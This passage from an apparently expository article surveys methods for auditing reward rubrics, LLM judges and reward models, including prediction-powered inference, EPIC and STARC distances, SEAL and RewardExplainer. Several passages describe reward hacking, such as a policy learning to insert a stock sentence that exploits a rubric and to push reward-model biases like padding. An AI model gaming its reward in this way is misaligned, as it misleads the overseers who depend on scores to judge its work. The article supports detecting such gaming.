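The middle row may be optimistic, since the participants in Wu's experiment missed 91% of the swapped answers. In a collection of 300,000 criteria, like Gunjal and colleagues', a fault that affects 0.1% of them still means 300 bad criteria.

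Engineers can also check the translation in reverse, as Inverse Constitutional AI does, by giving a judge only the text and counting how many of the person's original choices the judge reproduces. Repeating this with another person's text controls for shared tastes. Like a test on held-out choices, this method can't detect a wrong or incomplete reason in the text.

The engineer can also change one fact in the signal and translate it again. If the three-year-old becomes a fifteen-year-old, the criterion about small children should disappear and the one about length should stay. The engineer should first translate the unchanged complaint several times to see how much the output varies by chance. A translator can pass this test and still add the same invented detail to both translations, and the test covers only the facts the engineer thought to change.

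### Correcting model labels with a human sample

A model can check far more translations than people can, and a small human sample can correct the model's approval rate. Suppose a model approves 80% of 10,000 translations. People check a random 400 of them and approve 280, while the model approves 320 of the same 400. The model's approval rate on the sample is 10 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 70%.

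Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

where p̂ is the judge's approval rate on the large set, m is the number of items people checked, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's and the person's verdicts on item j, each 1 or 0. With a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

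A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on 60 of the 400 items, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 for the human verdicts alone. The 10,000 model labels then improve precision about as much as 170 extra human checks would. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on only 20 items, and the judge is too generous each time, the margin is 2.3 points.

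*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that correcting judge scores with only a few human labels can do worse than ordinary statistics, and its software requires at least 15 labels. But in the paper's simulations, standard tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that did not exist.

The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so a policy trained on them still learns from a judge that is too generous.

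### When a model may stand in for a rater

Some pipelines use a model's labels in place of people's. Agreement with the majority is a poor standard for deciding whether this is reasonable, because individual raters also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each rater in turn, using at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

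1. Set one rater aside and measure, for each item, how well that rater and the model each agree with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the cost of human labels.
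4. Repeat this for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and accept the model if it passes against at least half of them.

The size of the allowance, ε, can decide whether the model passes. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better on 15, the rater does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The model's share is 80% and the rater's is 85%. The model fails with ε = 0.1 (p = 0.20) but passes with ε = 0.2 (p = 0.006). Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. This makes the test more lenient on tasks that use experts, where human knowledge may matter most.

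On nine of ten data sets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some way of prompting. None passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to labeling preferences for training. But MT-Bench is a small data set, so a good model could have failed for lack of evidence.

Preference data often come from many people who each label a few items, so there is no fixed group of raters to set aside. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) handles this by repeatedly drawing several human labels per item, replacing one with the model's, and measuring how agreement changes. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by at most 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, which lowers agreement to 0.56. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 95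 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often sufficient.

Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest running the test within each group. Both tests also use the raters' shared judgment as the standard. If the raters all favor confident answers, a model with the same bias will pass more easily.

### From text to score

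To check the next link, an engineer can reverse or delete one criterion and see whether the score moves, as Bagaria and colleagues did with medical rubrics. Scoring twice with the unedited rubric, as Kim and colleagues did, gives a baseline. If the score moves in the right direction, the judge used the criterion, but this doesn't show that the criterion was worth including.

Swapping the judge for one from another model family shows how much the text leaves to interpretation. If the two judges give different scores on "states whether it is safe", the criterion needs more detail. If they agree, the wording may be clear, or both may accept the same false statement.

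The rest of the judge's prompt needs checking too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the judge's worked examples. Using mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, while using mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable.

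### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Reward code needs a different comparison that ignores harmless differences such as potential-based shaping. Training a policy on each program takes a lot of compute and can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. In training, the agent goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

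Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards directly. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Shaping that makes it more rewarding to enter s′ also makes it less rewarding to leave s′, so the added terms cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

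D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

An example environment has two places, home and goal, and a discount of γ = 0.9. The plain reward is 1 for every step that ends at the goal. The shaped reward adds a potential of 10 at the goal. The movement reward is 1 for every step from one place to the other.

| Step | Plain | Shaped | Movement | C(plain) | C(shaped) | C(movement) |
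|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Home to goal | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal to home | 0 | −10 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The plain and shaped rewards differ on three of the four steps, but their standard forms are identical, so the distance between them is 0. The movement reward matches the plain reward on two steps, but the distance between them is 0.71, and an agent trained on the movement reward would travel back and forth forever.

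Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much is lost by optimizing one instead of the other, provided that the sampled steps cover what the best policies do. An auditor who samples only ordinary behavior may miss the steps on which a policy would exploit the reward. EPIC may also compare rewards on steps that can't occur in the environment, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on those steps.

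*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines distances between rewards that take account of how the environment responds to actions. Such a distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, which is the middle of the three levels of fidelity described earlier. In small random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss from optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates can still be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, though the true distance was 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the two estimates were still in the right order.

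EPIC and STARC compare two rewards, but nobody can write down the parent's true reward to use as the second. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from several methods and putting more trust in a large cluster of similar ones. However, rewards from several language models could also form a large cluster because the models share a mistake.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead compares the reward's ranking of behavior with a person's. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) count the pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order (P) and in opposite orders (Q). Without ties, the coefficient is (P − Q) / (P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1. In their driving example, a safe trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks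 this driver above a parked car. If a person ranks the parked car higher but otherwise agrees with the reward, one of the six pairs among these four options is reversed, and the coefficient is 4/6 = 0.67. That is fairly high even though the reward prefers a driver who sometimes crashes to a parked car, so an auditor should read the reversed pairs too.

In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw the coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that it also helped people adjust rewards by hand and lowered their perceived workload by 30%. The paper also uses the coefficient as a training objective. An engineer who does this needs new rankings for the audit, because the reward has already been fitted to the old ones.

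### What a finished reward model rewards

A trained reward model has no criteria to edit, so auditors have to infer what it rewards from its scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They then fitted the equation

r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + error,

where r is the reward, α depends on the prompt, and each t is 1 if the text has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The weight β, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same. Training on these data changed the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

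SEAL also measures alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people rejected. It was 26% after training on the data. In 8% of all pairs, an earlier version of the model had agreed with people and the new one didn't. To test robustness, Revel and colleagues had another model reword some answers without changing their meaning, which lowered the reward model's agreement with people from 74% to 71%. The reward model was sensitive to how positive the wording was.

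When a reward model still disagrees with a human label after training, either one may be wrong. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. The human labels in the second group could be mistaken, or the two models could misread helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way, so someone has to read the pairs to find out.

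SEAL can find only features on its list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose explanations freely, such as "restates the user's details". Another model then adds this behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. He and colleagues use the results to train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass this test.

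For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed the tests in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Even a pass isn't conclusive, because the rewriting model may have changed something else, such as the length.

He and colleagues used the method to find six suspicious writing habits that a reward model favored, including padding, polished wording and assertive phrasing, and trained the model against them. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations accounted for only 2.5 points of the gain. A language model also helped decide which habits counted as biases. One of the six was giving precise uncertainty ranges, which careful answers sometimes need.

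An auditor can also score every possible short answer, which requires neither a list of features nor a model's explanations. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as a response. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violent criminals, but also to "pathologist" and an ordinary word for Black people. Across the models, references to several identity groups scored low, possibly because harmlessness training had taught the models to associate those words with abuse. Reward models built for similar purposes also ranked tokens very differently.

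The search can reveal faults that no auditor would have thought to test. But a policy rarely answers in one word, and trying every two-token answer would take at least 16 billion scores per prompt. Also, a word that scores low when offered as the greatest thing ever may not score low in a paragraph about history.

### From score to policy

Auditors should repeat all these checks on the trained policy's answers and compare them with answers from before training to catch bias substitution, such as the overconfidence that followed a length penalty. Prediction-powered inference also needs new human labels on the trained policy's answers, because the judge may score old answers 10 points too high and new ones 30 points too high.

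Training can also make a fault easier to find. A stock sentence that exploits the rubric might appear in only 0.1% of the original answers, so an engineer who checks 400 of them would probably miss it. If the policy learns to put the sentence in half of its answers, a sample of ten will almost certainly include it. An engineer who checks saved versions of the policy during training may be able to stop before the fault spreads that far.

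The Alignment Auditor works in the other direction and infers a reward from the policy's behavior. Bou and colleagues compare answers from before and after training and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features. Bayes' rule then gives a range of plausible weights instead of one estimate. The audit has three stages:

1. Add evidence in rounds and check that the range narrows. If it widens, the new evidence may conflict with the old, or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong.
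2. Look for inputs on which the plausible rewards disagree. Adding irrelevant keywords should make the inferred reward less certain. If it becomes more certain, it has probably learned a shortcut.
3. Train the original model on the average inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true reward.

In the main experiments, the true reward was a toxicity classifier, and training on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. The published version adds a test on helpfulness. An auditor could compare the range of inferred rewards with the rubric and look for weight on features that aren't in it. But the models tested had at most about a billion parameters. The range also includes only rewards of the assumed form, so if the true reward has another form, more evidence can narrow the range around a wrong answer.

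### When the auditor shares the translator's mistakes

These audits rely heavily on models, which label the features in SEAL, rewrite the answers in RewardExplainer and supply most of the labels in prediction-powered inference. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence, and the same is true of audits.

Suppose 10% of translations are wrong. An auditor model from an unrelated family catches 80% of the errors, without false alarms, and reports an error rate of 8%. A second auditor, which shares most of the translator's assumptions, catches only 20% of the errors and reports 2%. An engineer who chose between the auditors by their reports could easily pick the worse one, because its lower error rate makes the translator look better.

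Planting known errors helps show whether an auditor reports few errors because there are few or because it misses them. If an engineer deletes the mention of a child from 50 summaries and the auditor notices only 10 of the deletions, the 2% error rate it reported is probably much too low. Planted errors tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so even a good result may overstate what the auditor can find. If the true rate is about 10%, people who compare 400 random translations with the original complaints should find about 40 errors, including some that neither the translator nor the auditor would have recognized.
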